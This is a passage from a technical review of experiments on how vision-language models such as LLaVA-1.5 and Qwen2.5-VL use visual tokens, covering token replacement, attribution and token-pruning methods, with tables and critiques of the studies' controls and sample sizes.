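Integrated gradients, an attribution method, changes the input in small steps from a neutral starting point to the real tokens and adds up the gradient of a score along the way. Here the score was the logit of "Yes" when the model was asked whether the object is in the image. The method should therefore find the tokens that contributed most to that answer, wherever they are in the image, which makes it a stronger control than choosing tokens at random.

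The table gives the percentage of originally correct identifications that became incorrect after each replacement. LLaVA-Phi is a LLaVA model with a different language model. The token counts are averages for LLaVA-1.5's descriptions and yes/no questions.

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5, description | LLaVA-1.5, yes/no | LLaVA-1.5, open question | LLaVA-Phi, description | LLaVA-Phi, yes/no | LLaVA-Phi, open question |
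|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33 | 15 | 33 | 47 | 28 | 42 |
| Object and one ring (33.4) | 72 | 51 | 87 | 83 | 86 | 96 |
| Object and two rings (60) | 77 | 64 | 92 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Register tokens (3.1) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Random (60) | 7 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Random (250) | 24 | 0 | 17 | 21 | 2 | 15 |

In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, replacing 40 random tokens removed about 2% of the correct mentions, and replacing the 40 tokens with the highest integrated gradients removed 49%. Replacing the object's tokens and one ring of tokens around them removed 72%, although this was only 33.4 tokens on average. Replacing the object's tokens without the ring removed 33%. So the claim of "over 70%" depends on including the ring, and even then it doesn't hold for LLaVA-1.5's yes/no answers.

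Part of the spread between columns comes from the type of question. A model that tends to answer "yes" will often keep doing so when the evidence is gone. Schaumlöffel and colleagues measured this tendency after removing the object from pictures. LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 still reported the object in 56% to 70% of cases when asked a yes/no question, and in 27% to 45% when asked to list what was in the picture. An open question such as "What is on the truck?" has many possible wrong answers, so losing the object is more likely to show in the answer.

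A description can also omit a small object that the model can still recognise. When Neo and colleagues replaced 250 random tokens, LLaVA-1.5's descriptions lost 24% of their correct mentions, but no "Yes" answer became "No". Those 250 tokens are 43% of the image, so on average they include five or six of the object's 12.6 tokens. The remaining seven or so, with any information from neighbouring tokens, were enough to keep every "Yes" answer unchanged. An object's tokens evidently contain much of the same evidence, so replacing only some of them is a weak test of whether an answer depends on them.

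### The number of objects behind the percentages

The percentages for LLaVA-1.5 appear to come from far fewer objects than the set of 4,318 photographs suggests, which would make them less precise. For descriptions and yes/no questions, the figures for object and register tokens are all multiples of 1/39. For instance, 33.33% is 13 of 39, 71.79% is 28 of 39, and 51.28% is 20 of 39. The figures for random tokens are multiples of 1/41. So many matches would be extremely unlikely with thousands of objects. Neo and colleagues don't say how many objects each percentage covers or how that number relates to the 4,318 photographs.

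If there were 39 objects, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 56% to 83% for the 72% loss and 34% to 64% for the 49% loss with integrated gradients. Removing the object's tokens and the ring around them caused nine more losses than removing the tokens chosen by integrated gradients (28 against 19), which is weak evidence of a real difference. The results for the open questions are consistent with a sample of 90, probably the questions LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly before any tokens were removed, out of the 100 that Neo and colleagues wrote.

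The results for LLaVA-Phi are firmer. Its percentages are consistent with samples of about 1,140 objects for descriptions, 488 for yes/no questions and 53 for open questions. Replacing the object tokens changed 139 of the 488 yes/no answers, and also replacing one ring of surrounding tokens raised that to 422. Replacing random tokens changed at most nine answers, even when Neo and colleagues replaced 250 tokens. The basic finding therefore doesn't depend on the small LLaVA-1.5 sample, although the exact size of the LLaVA-1.5 losses does.

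### What the filter leaves out

The large losses after token replacement are evidence that most of the usable information was near the object, and the noise filter did not guarantee them. Noise over the pixels prevents the encoder from copying anything from the object to other positions, while token replacement leaves any such copies in place. If the encoder had spread the object's identity over the whole picture, the model would have failed on the noisy image but still succeeded after token replacement.

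However, the filter makes the losses larger than they would be in an ordinary collection of photographs. It drops the objects that the model can infer from their surroundings, which are those it is most likely to still identify after token replacement. Suppose a model identifies 100 objects and could have guessed 40 of them from context. If token replacement destroys 72% of the other 60 identifications and none of the 40, the total loss is 43%.

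Neo and colleagues don't report how many photographs their filter removed. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used a similar filter, with inpainted copies instead of noisy ones, and kept 2,248 of 6,403 annotated objects, or 35%. Their filter also drops any object that one of their three models missed in the original picture, so this percentage doesn't show how often context alone is enough. Because of the filtering, both studies' results apply to a selected group of objects.

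### A larger test with names and boxes

Schaumlöffel and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 with the 2,248 objects, which covered between 0.4% and 60% of the image. They first corrected COCO's outlines, some of which are coarse. They tested classification, in which the model lists the objects it sees, and localisation, in which it gives the coordinates of a box around an object named in the question.

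They scored each box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the correct box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect box has an IoU of 1. They calculated the share of boxes with an IoU above 0.5, above 0.7 and above 0.9, and averaged the three results.

| Accuracy (%), classification / localisation | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL-3.5-8B |
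|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 58.1 / 35.3 | 65.3 / 47.0 | 83.3 / 72.6 |
| Object tokens | 19.4 / 5.9 | 31.4 / 7.4 | 33.2 / 11.3 |
| Object tokens and one ring | 11.3 / 0.7 | 15.1 / 0.6 | 23.7 / 3.8 |
| Highest integrated gradients, similar number | 44.0 / 15.8 | 49.2 / 13.1 | 71.0 / 16.2 |
| Random tokens, similar number | 56.6 / 35.1 | 63.9 / 45.3 | 83.0 / 70.5 |

The object tokens were about 8% of all visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5. Replacing them lowered the 7B model's classification accuracy by 38.7 percentage points, while replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it by 1.5 points. The drops were 50.1 and 0.3 points in InternVL-3.5. All three models lost between 83% and 85% of their correct boxes. InternVL-3.5 still classified 81.7% of the objects correctly when the researchers replaced 48% of its visual tokens at random, so which tokens are replaced matters much more than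 how many.

When the experiment was repeated on Pascal VOC, another collection of annotated photographs, the effects ranked in the same order but differed in size. Replacing the object tokens made LLaVA-1.5-13B lose 52% of its correct classifications on COCO but only 34% on Pascal VOC, where its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 54.8%. A single figure for how much a model depends on object tokens is therefore hard to defend, even for one model and one task.

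Integrated gradients were a poor guide to the tokens needed for classification. InternVL-3.5 still classified 59.5% of the objects correctly without the 48% of tokens they ranked highest. They were a much better guide to the tokens needed for localisation. On Pascal VOC, removing the tokens they ranked highest reduced InternVL-3.5's localisation accuracy to 27.0%, close to the 26.4% that remained after removing the object tokens. Redundancy may explain the difference, because a few leftover pieces of a dog are enough to name it, while an accurate box requires evidence from every side.

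The filter keeps only objects that all three models identified in the original picture, yet the models classify only 58% to 83% of them correctly before any replacement. Schaumlöffel and colleagues don't explain the gap. Perhaps the filter used a different question from the test. If so, it may also have kept some objects that the models list from context, and some of the 19% to 33% of answers that are still correct after replacement could be guesses.

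### Why the ring of neighbours matters

Also removing one ring of tokens around the object more than doubled the loss in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, from 33% to 72%. In the larger test, removing the object tokens alone caused most of the loss. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 67% of its correct classifications that way and 81% with the ring removed too. The objects in that test were larger, about 46 tokens on average in LLaVA-1.5, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues counted a token as part of the object if even one pixel overlapped. Both differences would leave less of the object in the ring.

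There are several possible reasons for the ring's effect, and the experiments don't separate them:

- The encoder may have copied information about the object to the positions next to it.
- The ring may contain pieces of the object itself, because the outline was too tight or didn't line up with the token grid.
- The ring contains whatever touches the object, such as the saucer under a cup, which helps a model guess what was there.
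- A large block of identical mean tokens may disturb the model more than the same number of scattered ones.

Descriptions of LLaVA-1.5's preprocessing conflict on whether it crops or pads the image, so misalignment is worth checking for. The wrong mapping can select tokens one or more grid positions away from the object. If the object is three tokens wide, a sideways shift of one position leaves a third of it untouched, and adding one ring of neighboring tokens to the selection covers that third. Nothing in the results shows that this happened, but it would produce a pattern like the one Neo and colleagues found.

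The random controls don't rule out the fourth reason, because both studies scattered their random tokens across the image. In the pixel experiments by Song and colleagues, compact holes did far more damage than scattered ones. A block of 33 mean tokens placed elsewhere in the image would be a fairer comparison.

It would also help to replace the ring and leave the object tokens in place. If replacing the ring alone had almost no effect, but replacing it along with the object doubled the loss from replacing the object alone, the two regions would probably contain duplicate evidence. Encoding the picture again with the object hidden, and taking only the ring's tokens from that version, would show whether the encoder had copied the evidence from the object into the ring.

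Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced only the object's interior tokens and left its outermost tokens in place. Classification accuracy fell by 2.8 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 1.5 points in InternVL-3.5, and didn't fall at all in LLaVA-1.5-13B. So the interior is rarely necessary when the edge remains. When they replaced the edge tokens too, accuracy in LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by another 36 points.

Nobody tested the edge alone, so this doesn't mean that edges are more informative than interiors. The average also probably includes many small objects with no interior at this resolution. An object two tokens wide consists entirely of edge tokens, so replacing its interior changes nothing.

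### Register tokens

For object identification, the evidence is against the main alternative to the idea that information stays near the object, which is that the language model reads a summary from register tokens. When Neo and colleagues replaced an average of 3.1 register tokens per image, LLaVA-1.5 lost 5% of its correct mentions and none of its correct yes/no answers. In the larger test, replacing about 1% of LLaVA-1.5's tokens to test the same alternative raised the 7B model's classification accuracy from 58.1% to 59.5%, and InternVL-3.5's accuracy hardly changed.

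Replacing the register tokens had only a small effect, but this alone proves little, because the object tokens remained and could be sufficient. The models also failed on most objects when researchers replaced the object and its ring and left most or all of the register tokens in place. The register tokens were therefore neither necessary nor usually sufficient for these objects.

Both studies used mean replacement, so they tested only the content of the register tokens. Replacing them with zeros might have done more damage, as it did in the encoder that Parodi and colleagues studied. The effect of removing sink tokens, which attract a lot of attention and also appear in research on pruning, may likewise depend on what replaces them.

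Neo and colleagues also found that information can be readable in a token with little effect on the answer. They used the logit lens, which shows the word that the model's output stage would assign to the vector at a token's position in a given layer. In a picture of apples, several background positions gave numbers that seemed to be counts of the apples. Overwriting those visual tokens barely changed the description, and some positions still gave numbers. Neo and colleagues suspect that the language model created these signals during its own processing.

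### Two views of the same object

In InternVL-3.5, replacing the object's tokens in either the tiles or the shrunken copy lowered classification accuracy by only 7 to 10 points, while replacing them in both lowered it by 50. Localisation depended more on the shrunken copy. Accuracy fell by 9.7 points when Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the object's tokens in the tiles, by 36.4 when they replaced them in the shrunken copy, and by 61.4 when they replaced them in both. This difference makes sense because a box has to refer to the whole image, and only the shrunken copy shows the whole image at once.

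Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the relation between the views as synergy rather than redundancy. The numbers suggest the opposite if we calculate the interaction between the views, as defined earlier. For classification it is

$$83.3 - 76.7 - 73.8 + 33.2 = -34.0$$

percentage points. For localisation it is about −15. A negative interaction is what we got for the two dogs, where either one was enough. If the views were synergistic in this sense, losing one would do most of the damage and losing the other as well would add little.

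The views can still contain different details. Replacing either view severely damaged localisation for small objects, while replacing only the tile tokens slightly improved it for large ones. So the overlap between the views seems to depend on object size, because a large object is clear enough in the shrunken copy, but a small one may cover only a few tokens there.

### Moving tokens instead of removing them

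Removing an object's tokens shows that a model needs them but not how it uses them. Schaumlöffel and colleagues therefore also filled one or two rings of positions around an object with random copies of the object's own tokens, so the enlarged region might have an eye below a mouth. With one ring, the predicted boxes agreed best with the correct box enlarged by one token on each side, and with two rings, they agreed best with the box enlarged by two.

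This is better evidence than another large drop in accuracy would be, because the answer followed the content the experimenters put in. Damage to the input can easily make a box wrong, but there is no obvious reason it would make the box wrong by exactly one token on each side.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also shuffled the tokens inside the object's outline. Classification stayed within half a point of its original value in all three models, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's localisation accuracy stayed at 35.3%. They call this containerization, meaning that the object tokens jointly mark out a region and their arrangement inside it matters little. This description fits LLaVA-1.5 well but InternVL-3.5 less well, since InternVL-3.5's localisation accuracy fell from 72.6% to 37.7% after the same shuffle.

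Shuffling all the visual tokens destroyed localisation, as expected, but LLaVA-1.5-7B's classification accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.4%, and InternVL-3.5's fell by only about two points. These models apparently need the right tokens to list what is in a photograph, but the tokens can be in almost any order. A test of object names can therefore completely miss damage to the image's layout.

### Left and right without the object

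In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested questions about the relation between two objects. They started with 614 photographs from What's Up, a benchmark in which a target object is to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind a reference object. After labelling both objects in each photograph and applying an inpainting filter like the one used by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, they replaced the tokens of either the target or the reference with an average visual token. The models had to give a box for each object and choose the relation from four options.

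The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are the most useful:

| Tokens replaced (% of the image) | Target box (%) | Reference box (%) | Relation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 86.6 | 96.1 |
| Target (4.2) | 19.6 | 86.3 | 94.8 |
| Target and one ring (6.7) | 2.6 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| Reference (6.5) | 84.3 | 25.6 | 95.8 |
| Reference and one ring (10.2) | 83.3 | 4.3 | 92.8 |
| Random (6.7) | 83.3 | 85.7 | 94.5 |

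Replacing the target's tokens lowered its localisation accuracy by 65 points but lowered the accuracy of relation answers by only 1.3 points, or about eight of at most 614 questions. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered relation accuracy by 0.7 points, which leaves a corrected effect of 0.6. For the reference's tokens, the corrected effect is slightly negative. Including one ring around the target again made a difference, with a loss of 6.4 points, or 4.8 after subtracting the loss from random tokens.

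The LLaVA-1.5 results add little. With the full image, the 7B model chose the correct relation 24.8% of the time, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Its accuracy stayed flat after every replacement because it was already at chance. The 13B model started at 40.2%, so its accuracy could drop, but by much less than Qwen2.5-VL's.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a vision-language model has to connect the question to the objects but doesn't need their precise locations to judge how they relate. This is plausible, and part of the contrast follows from how the answers are scored. Suppose the correct box is 100 by 100 pixels and the model's box is the same size but 50 pixels too far left. The boxes share 5,000 square pixels and together cover 15,000, so the IoU is 0.33. The model's box fails at all three thresholds, although it may still be on the correct side of the reference object. A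 model that locates the target only roughly would therefore lose most of its correct boxes but keep most of its correct left/right answers.

Another experiment shows that the two tasks share some of the model's machinery. Liu and colleagues ran the model once on the original picture and once on a copy with the target painted out. They then inserted the output of one attention head from the original run into the other run and calculated

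$$\text{MF} = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{patched}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{src}}}$$

Here $L$ is the average negative log-probability of the correct answer's tokens, measured on the painted-out copy (base), the copy with the head's output inserted (patched) and the original picture (src). If these values are 2.0, 1.4 and 0.5, inserting the head's output lowers $L$ by 0.6, while the gap between base and src is 1.5, so the mediation fraction (MF) is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4.

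In Qwen2.5-VL, only two heads ranked in the top ten for both localisation and relations. But when Liu and colleagues switched off the heads that mattered most for localisation, relation accuracy also dropped sharply. So the correct relation answers after token replacement don't show that the model normally ignores where the objects are.

### The hole as a clue

Another possible explanation, inferred from the method, is that the block of mean tokens reveals the target's position, as the shape of a pixel mask can. If the question asks where the mug is relative to the plate, and the picture shows a plate with a strange gap to its left, the model could use the gap to answer "left". That answer would have little to do with how the model reasons about intact pictures.

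The loss of correct boxes is only weak evidence against this explanation. A model that uses the gap could draw a box around it, but a rough box might fail the strict IoU thresholds. A better objection is that relation accuracy falls when adding a ring makes the gap larger. Accuracy may fall because the larger gap covers part of the other object or the surface between them, and the encoder may have stored some of the layout in that background, as it did with the red and blue squares.

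Liu and colleagues also used attention knockout, preventing all tokens after the image from attending to the object tokens. When they did this in every layer, LLaVA-1.5-13B's relation accuracy fell towards chance, and Qwen2.5-VL was harmed more than when they blocked the same number of random tokens. Knockout caused a larger loss than mean replacement, which still lets the question's tokens attend to the object's positions. We would expect this if those positions were useful even without their content. But the comparison is uncertain, because Liu and colleagues replaced only one object at a time and don't make clear whether they blocked one object or both.

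A model might be able to guess the relation without the block of mean tokens marking where the mug was. Photographs of two objects usually have the pair near the centre, so if the plate is right of centre, the mug is probably to its left. Asking the relation question about the painted-out copies would test this, because they contain neither the mug nor a block of mean tokens. Liu and colleagues used the copies to check that the model no longer identified the object, which doesn't show whether it could still guess the relation.

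To test whether the model relies on the gap, an experimenter could replace both objects' tokens with mean tokens at once. The two blocks would still mark two positions but wouldn't show which one was the mug, so left/right accuracy should drop to about half if the model depends on the gaps, unless their shapes reveal which object is which. The experimenter could instead fill the target's positions with real background tokens from the same picture, which leaves a much less obvious gap. If Qwen2.5-VL still answered nearly 95% of the questions correctly, the gap could hardly explain its accuracy.

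## Why most visual tokens can be pruned

LLaVA-1.5 usually fails to identify an object once an experimenter has replaced about 33 tokens on and around it. Yet engineers can delete more than 500 of the model's 576 visual tokens with little loss in performance on many benchmarks. This practice, called token pruning, saves computation. In *S2Prune*, Jia, Tang and Yang (2026) cut the visual tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 576 to 64, which reduced the number of arithmetic operations from 8.2 to 1.6 trillion and the time to process the prompt from 57 to 29 milliseconds.

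FastV, from *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024), is an early pruning method that later studies still use for comparison. It is based on the observation that visual tokens make up much of the input, but attention over them is very inefficient in the deep layers. FastV therefore ranks visual tokens by the attention they receive and removes the lowest-ranked ones after the language model's second layer. The paper reports large reductions in computation with no loss of performance, but this holds only for some models, tasks and numbers of tokens.

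### Attention and diversity

Attention-based methods keep the tokens with the highest attention weights. Some take these weights from the language model, and *Bifocal* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that they often use the last token of the question to represent the whole question. Others take the weights from the image encoder. In CLIP, a summary token called CLS collects information from all the patches, and its attention weights show which patches it draws on most. A selection based on CLS is the same for every question about the image.

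Ranking tokens by attention can keep redundant ones. If a dog fills 40 patches and all of them rank highly, its tokens take 40 of the 64 available places, although a few might have been enough.

Diversity-based methods avoid this by choosing tokens that differ from each other. Song, Ham and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?*, use a version that also considers the question. For two tokens $z_i$ and $z_j$, with relevance scores $r_i$ and $r_j$ and similarity $\kappa$, they calculate

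$$L_{ij} = r_i \, \kappa(z_i, z_j) \, r_j$$

and look for the set of tokens whose matrix $L$ has the largest determinant. If a token's similarity to itself is 1, the determinant for two tokens is

$$r_1^2 \, r_2^2 \, \big(1 - \kappa(z_1, z_2)^2\big)$$

Suppose all relevance scores are 1. Two patches of the same sky with a similarity of 0.95 give 0.10, while a patch of sky and a patch of dog with a similarity of 0.2 give 0.96. The method therefore ranks the sky and dog patches above the two sky patches.

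For LLaVA-1.5, Song and colleagues reverse the sign of the relevance score because CLIP patches from the background are often more similar to the question than patches from the object it asks about. A map of these similarities would therefore be a poor guide to which parts of the image the model's answer depends on.

### Scores after pruning

Song and colleagues tested pruning methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B with nine benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of the full model's score that remained.

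| Method | How it selects tokens | 128 tokens | 64 tokens | 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | Attention in the language model | 84.2 | 72.4 | not reported |
| DivPrune | Diversity | 96.6 | 93.4 | 89.7 |
| VisPruner | Encoder attention and diversity | 98.6 | 95.0 | 89.5 |
| EADP | Relevance to the question, spread over the image | 98.3 | 95.7 | 93.9 |
| CDPruner | Diversity and relevance to the question | 98.3 | 96.0 | 93.1 |
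| CoRePruner | CDPruner's criteria plus stable encoder attention | 99.3 | 97.6 | 95.0 |

CoRePruner is Song and colleagues' own method. It encodes four altered copies of each image to find out which attention weights are stable, so it saves less time than one would expect from its token count. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an answer took 323 milliseconds without pruning, 233 with CoRePruner and 109 with VisPruner.

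FastV doesn't score low on every model. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it kept 99.1% of the full score with 512 of 1,296 tokens, slightly more than DivPrune or CDPruner. With 128 tokens, it kept 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for CoRePruner.

The averages also depend heavily on which benchmarks they include. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 69.5 both with all its tokens and with the 32 that CDPruner selected. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, it scored 85.9 with all its tokens and 87.9 with the 32 selected. Of the nine benchmarks, only TextVQA is mainly about reading text, and none requires the model to give an object's location.

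Randomly chosen tokens are enough to get much of the score that remains after pruning. GQA consists of questions about objects, their properties and their relations in photographs. LLaVA-1.5 answered 61.9% of them correctly with all tokens and 55.2% with 64 random tokens. Choosing the 64 tokens with the highest encoder attention raised this only to 55.6%, and FastV's selection lowered it to 46.1%.

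Attention does contain some information about which tokens are useful. When Song and colleagues deleted the most attended tokens and kept 64 of the others, accuracy fell to 38.7%. A likely explanation for these figures is that the most attended tokens are individually useful but repeat each other, while random tokens are spread over the whole image.

### Why a surviving token need not be the evidence

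The answer does not necessarily depend on the particular tokens that survive pruning. Even if 64 tokens are enough for the correct answer, a different 64 may be enough too.

Song and colleagues compared the 64 tokens that received the most encoder attention with the 64 selected by a diversity criterion. Across four benchmarks, the IoU of the two selections (the number of tokens in both divided by the number in at least one) was between 0.18 and 0.26, or about 20 to 26 shared tokens. Two random selections would share about seven, so the criteria agree more often than chance but still differ on more than half of their tokens. The two selections gave close scores on some benchmarks (61.3 and 61.2 on MMBench, 52.1 and 51.7 on TextVQA) and scores further apart on GQA (55.6 for attention and 58.7 for diversity).

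Variants with similar scores can also get different questions right. Song and colleagues compared which GQA questions an attention-only and a diversity-only variant of CoRePruner answered correctly. Only the diversity variant was right on 8.1% of all questions, and only the attention variant was right on 5.3%, so their results differed on 13.4%, or nearly 1,700 of 12,578. Two runs of the attention variant with different altered copies of the images differed on only 2.4%.

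The 2.4% control rules out ordinary variation between runs, but those runs probably kept very similar tokens. Comparing two random selections of 64 tokens would show how much disagreement comes from differing selections alone. Mild changes to the image, such as blur or noise, also changed whether the unpruned model was right on 4.3% to 5.6% of the questions. Some of the 13.4% may therefore come from questions on which the model was already close to switching answers.

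The figures also imply that for about 64% of the questions, at least one variant was right, while the full model answers only 61.9% correctly. So pruning sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. In those cases, the surviving tokens can't be a summary of what the full model used, because the full model gave a different answer.

A token's position can also affect whether it is kept. In about 1,000 images, Jia and colleagues found that nearly 58% of the tokens FastV kept were near the edges, a region that makes up only about 31% of the image. They found almost the same preference in the ranking used by FEATHER, a 2025 method from *Feather the Throttle* that adds evenly spaced tokens to improve coverage. The preference remained when the ranking ignored rotary position information and when it came from layer 8 instead of layer 3. The objects of interest are very unlikely to have been at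 the edges that often across so many different images and questions.

Attention weights can also change when the relevant content doesn't. Song and colleagues altered the colour of an image's padding, added mild noise or changed its resolution, and the attention ranking shifted noticeably. They measured the instability of token $i$ by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of its attention over the altered copies divided by the mean:

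$$u_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}$$

Among tokens with similar average attention, removing the unstable ones reduced accuracy on GQA less than removing the stable ones did. A high attention weight in a single run is therefore weak evidence that a token matters.

Testing whether a surviving token was evidence for the original answer requires removing it from the complete sequence and comparing the effect with that of matched random removal. The model may also have relied on a token that a pruning method discards, if another token can take its place. FastV adds a smaller complication because it removes visual tokens only after the text tokens have had two layers to take information from them.

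### Sink tokens and dead tokens

Some visual tokens may be removable because they contain no information about the image. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) grouped LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens by similarity and compared the groups across photographs. About 40% of the tokens were almost the same in every photograph. The team divided these into "sink tokens", which attract a lot of attention in the encoder or the language model, and "dead tokens", which attract very little. The team called the other 60% "alive".

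The dead tokens were the largest group, about 30% of all visual tokens. The average dead tokens of different images had a cosine similarity above 0.98. Dead tokens received less than 8% of the text's attention in every layer and changed little from one layer to the next.

Fan and colleagues removed each group before the language model's first layer and tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on twelve benchmarks:

| Tokens removed | General questions | Text reading | Localisation | Hallucination | Average |
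|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| Sink tokens | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| Dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many random tokens that weren't dead | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

The random control in the last row makes the result for dead tokens convincing. Removing dead tokens didn't lower any of the four scores, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered all of them. The difference is 1.5 points for general questions and 9.2 for localisation, so a test with only general questions would barely have distinguished empty tokens from tokens with content.

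Fan and colleagues report no such control for the sink tokens. Sink tokens make up only about a tenth of the image tokens, so removing the same number of random tokens might also have had little effect. Fan and colleagues also removed the sink and dead tokens in separate tests. It is reasonable to infer that 40% of the tokens can be removed without loss, but confirming this would require a test that removes both groups together.

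Removing the language model's visual sinks shifted attention to similar tokens in the text at the start of the prompt. The sinks evidently absorbed attention that had no better target, but other tokens could do this instead. This fits the earlier finding that replacing register tokens barely affected object identification.

Dead tokens may also matter when choosing a baseline value. When tokens are averaged over many images, the alive ones partly cancel because their vectors differ, while the dead ones add up because they point in nearly the same direction. The mean token in LLaVA-1.5 may therefore resemble a dead token more than a typical alive one. If so, mean replacement would put a kind of token the model often receives in the object's place, which would reduce missingness bias. Comparing the mean token with an actual dead token as replacements would test this.

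LLaVA-1.5-13B has the same repetitive groups of tokens, but Fan and colleagues didn't find them in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. They take this as a sign that newer encoders produce more varied tokens. Pruning also works on Qwen2.5-VL, so empty tokens can't be the general explanation. Even in LLaVA-1.5, empty tokens explain only part of the effect. About 346 of the 576 tokens are alive, so a method that keeps 64 must discard at least 282 tokens that carry information about the image.

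### Three meanings of redundancy

Researchers often describe prunable tokens as redundant, a word that covers three different situations. Take a photograph of a dog on a lawn beside a street sign:

| Meaning | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The token has no content | A dead token, the same in every photograph | Replace it with its average over many images; answers should stay the same for any question |
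| Other tokens have the same content | One of several tokens that show the dog | Remove the duplicates separately, then together; only the joint removal should change the answer |
| The question doesn't require the content | A token that shows the sign, when the question is about the dog | Make the same removal and ask about the sign |

The distinction matters for attribution because all three kinds of token can have a removal effect near zero. An empty token was not evidence for the answer, but a duplicated token may well have been. A token that shows the sign was irrelevant to the question about the dog, though it may be the only evidence for another question.

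Fan and colleagues suggest another explanation, that random pruning works because so few visual tokens carry an object's meaning. They compared each visual token with the vectors of all words in the model's vocabulary and looked at the five most similar words. When the tokens entered the language model, only about 2% of those inside an object's bounding box had the object's name among the five. The share rose to about 10% after the seventh layer.

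This implication seems backwards for random pruning, which doesn't spare the few tokens that matter. If only one of an object's twelve tokens contained its identity, keeping 11% of the tokens at random would lose that token 89% of the time. The results of random pruning are easier to explain if many tokens contain usable information about the object, including tokens that don't closely match its name.

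### How much of the image a benchmark requires

A benchmark score can stay high after pruning because answering the questions requires little of the image. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) starts with an example. Randomly removing 75% of the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lowered accuracy on POPE by only about 3%. With 25% removed, two larger models did slightly better than with all tokens.

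They then tested seven models without any image. On POPE, accuracy fell to between 50% and 57%, about what guessing yes or no would give, so the benchmark requires the picture. On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that call for general knowledge, the models still answered 38% to 51% correctly. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so part of that score comes from the question alone.

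Blacking out 75% of the picture's area had an effect between these extremes, lowering LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE from 94% to 76%. This loss of 18 points is far greater than the loss of about 3 for tokens, although Lan and colleagues consider the two results similar. Part of the difference may come from information the encoder had already copied into the remaining tokens, and part from the unfamiliar look of a mostly black picture.

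Lan and colleagues also masked the object named in each question, using only POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes". LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 97% of them with the original picture, 87% with the object's outline blacked out and 71% with a black rectangle over the object. When they used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one, LLaVA-1.5 still answered "yes" to 63%, and the best of the six models tested did so for 27%.

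Some of these answers may come from the object's silhouette and others from the surrounding scene or a general tendency to say "yes". POPE would count them all as correct even though the object's own content was gone, so it can't show whether a pruning method has preserved the object's tokens.

Lan and colleagues got more information from a graded score, $\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$ for the first word of the answer. This margin shrank when they masked or replaced the object, but it often stayed positive, so the answer remained "yes". Reporting the same margin in pruning studies would reveal a loss of evidence before it changed any answers.

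### Reading text

Questions about text require many more visual tokens. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Visual Tokens Do We Need?*, removed random tokens from LLaVA-NeXT-8B, which uses up to 2,880 for an image:

| Tokens removed at random | GQA | POPE | TextVQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 87.8 | 65.4 | 78.2 |
| 50% | 65.0 | 86.5 | 58.2 | 61.5 |
| 70% | 64.2 | 85.0 | 49.5 | 48.4 |
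| 90% | 60.6 | 79.6 | 31.7 | 27.6 |

Removing half the tokens lowered the score by 0.4 points on GQA and by 16.7 points on DocVQA, which consists of questions about scanned documents. The removal method was the same, so the difference must come from the images and questions. For general questions about photographs, many tokens are duplicates or irrelevant, but in a document, a single token may contain the digit that the question is about.

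Careful token selection helps a model read text in photographs after pruning. With 90% of the tokens removed, Jiang and colleagues' method, G-Prune, scored 59.3 on TextVQA, against 53.5 for FastV and 31.7 for random removal. G-Prune connects similar tokens and keeps the most representative ones, whether they belong to the main object or the background. On DocVQA, it scored only 48.9, compared with 78.2 without pruning. A sign or label usually covers a small part of a photograph, so a method can keep most of the tokens that show it. Text covers much more of a full page, so fewer tokens can be discarded without losing some of it.

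Jia and colleagues found an even larger contrast when they used FastV on another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. With only 40 of 729 visual tokens kept, the model's score on OCRBench, a test of reading text, fell from 49.7 to 8.0, or 16% of the original. Its score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, fell from 45.3 to 42.0, or 93% of the original. Only a run without images would show whether MMMU requires a rough impression of the picture or hardly any picture.

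The paper's own method, S2Prune, kept more of the text score but still lost over half of it, scoring 22.1 with 40 tokens. It gives every region of the image at least one token and assigns the rest to regions with strong local contrast, such as edges and letters. With 160 tokens, S2Prune scored 41.7 on OCRBench and FastV scored 24.9. The choice of tokens therefore matters a lot for tasks that depend on detail, although random selection did nearly as well as encoder attention on GQA.

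### Finding an object's location

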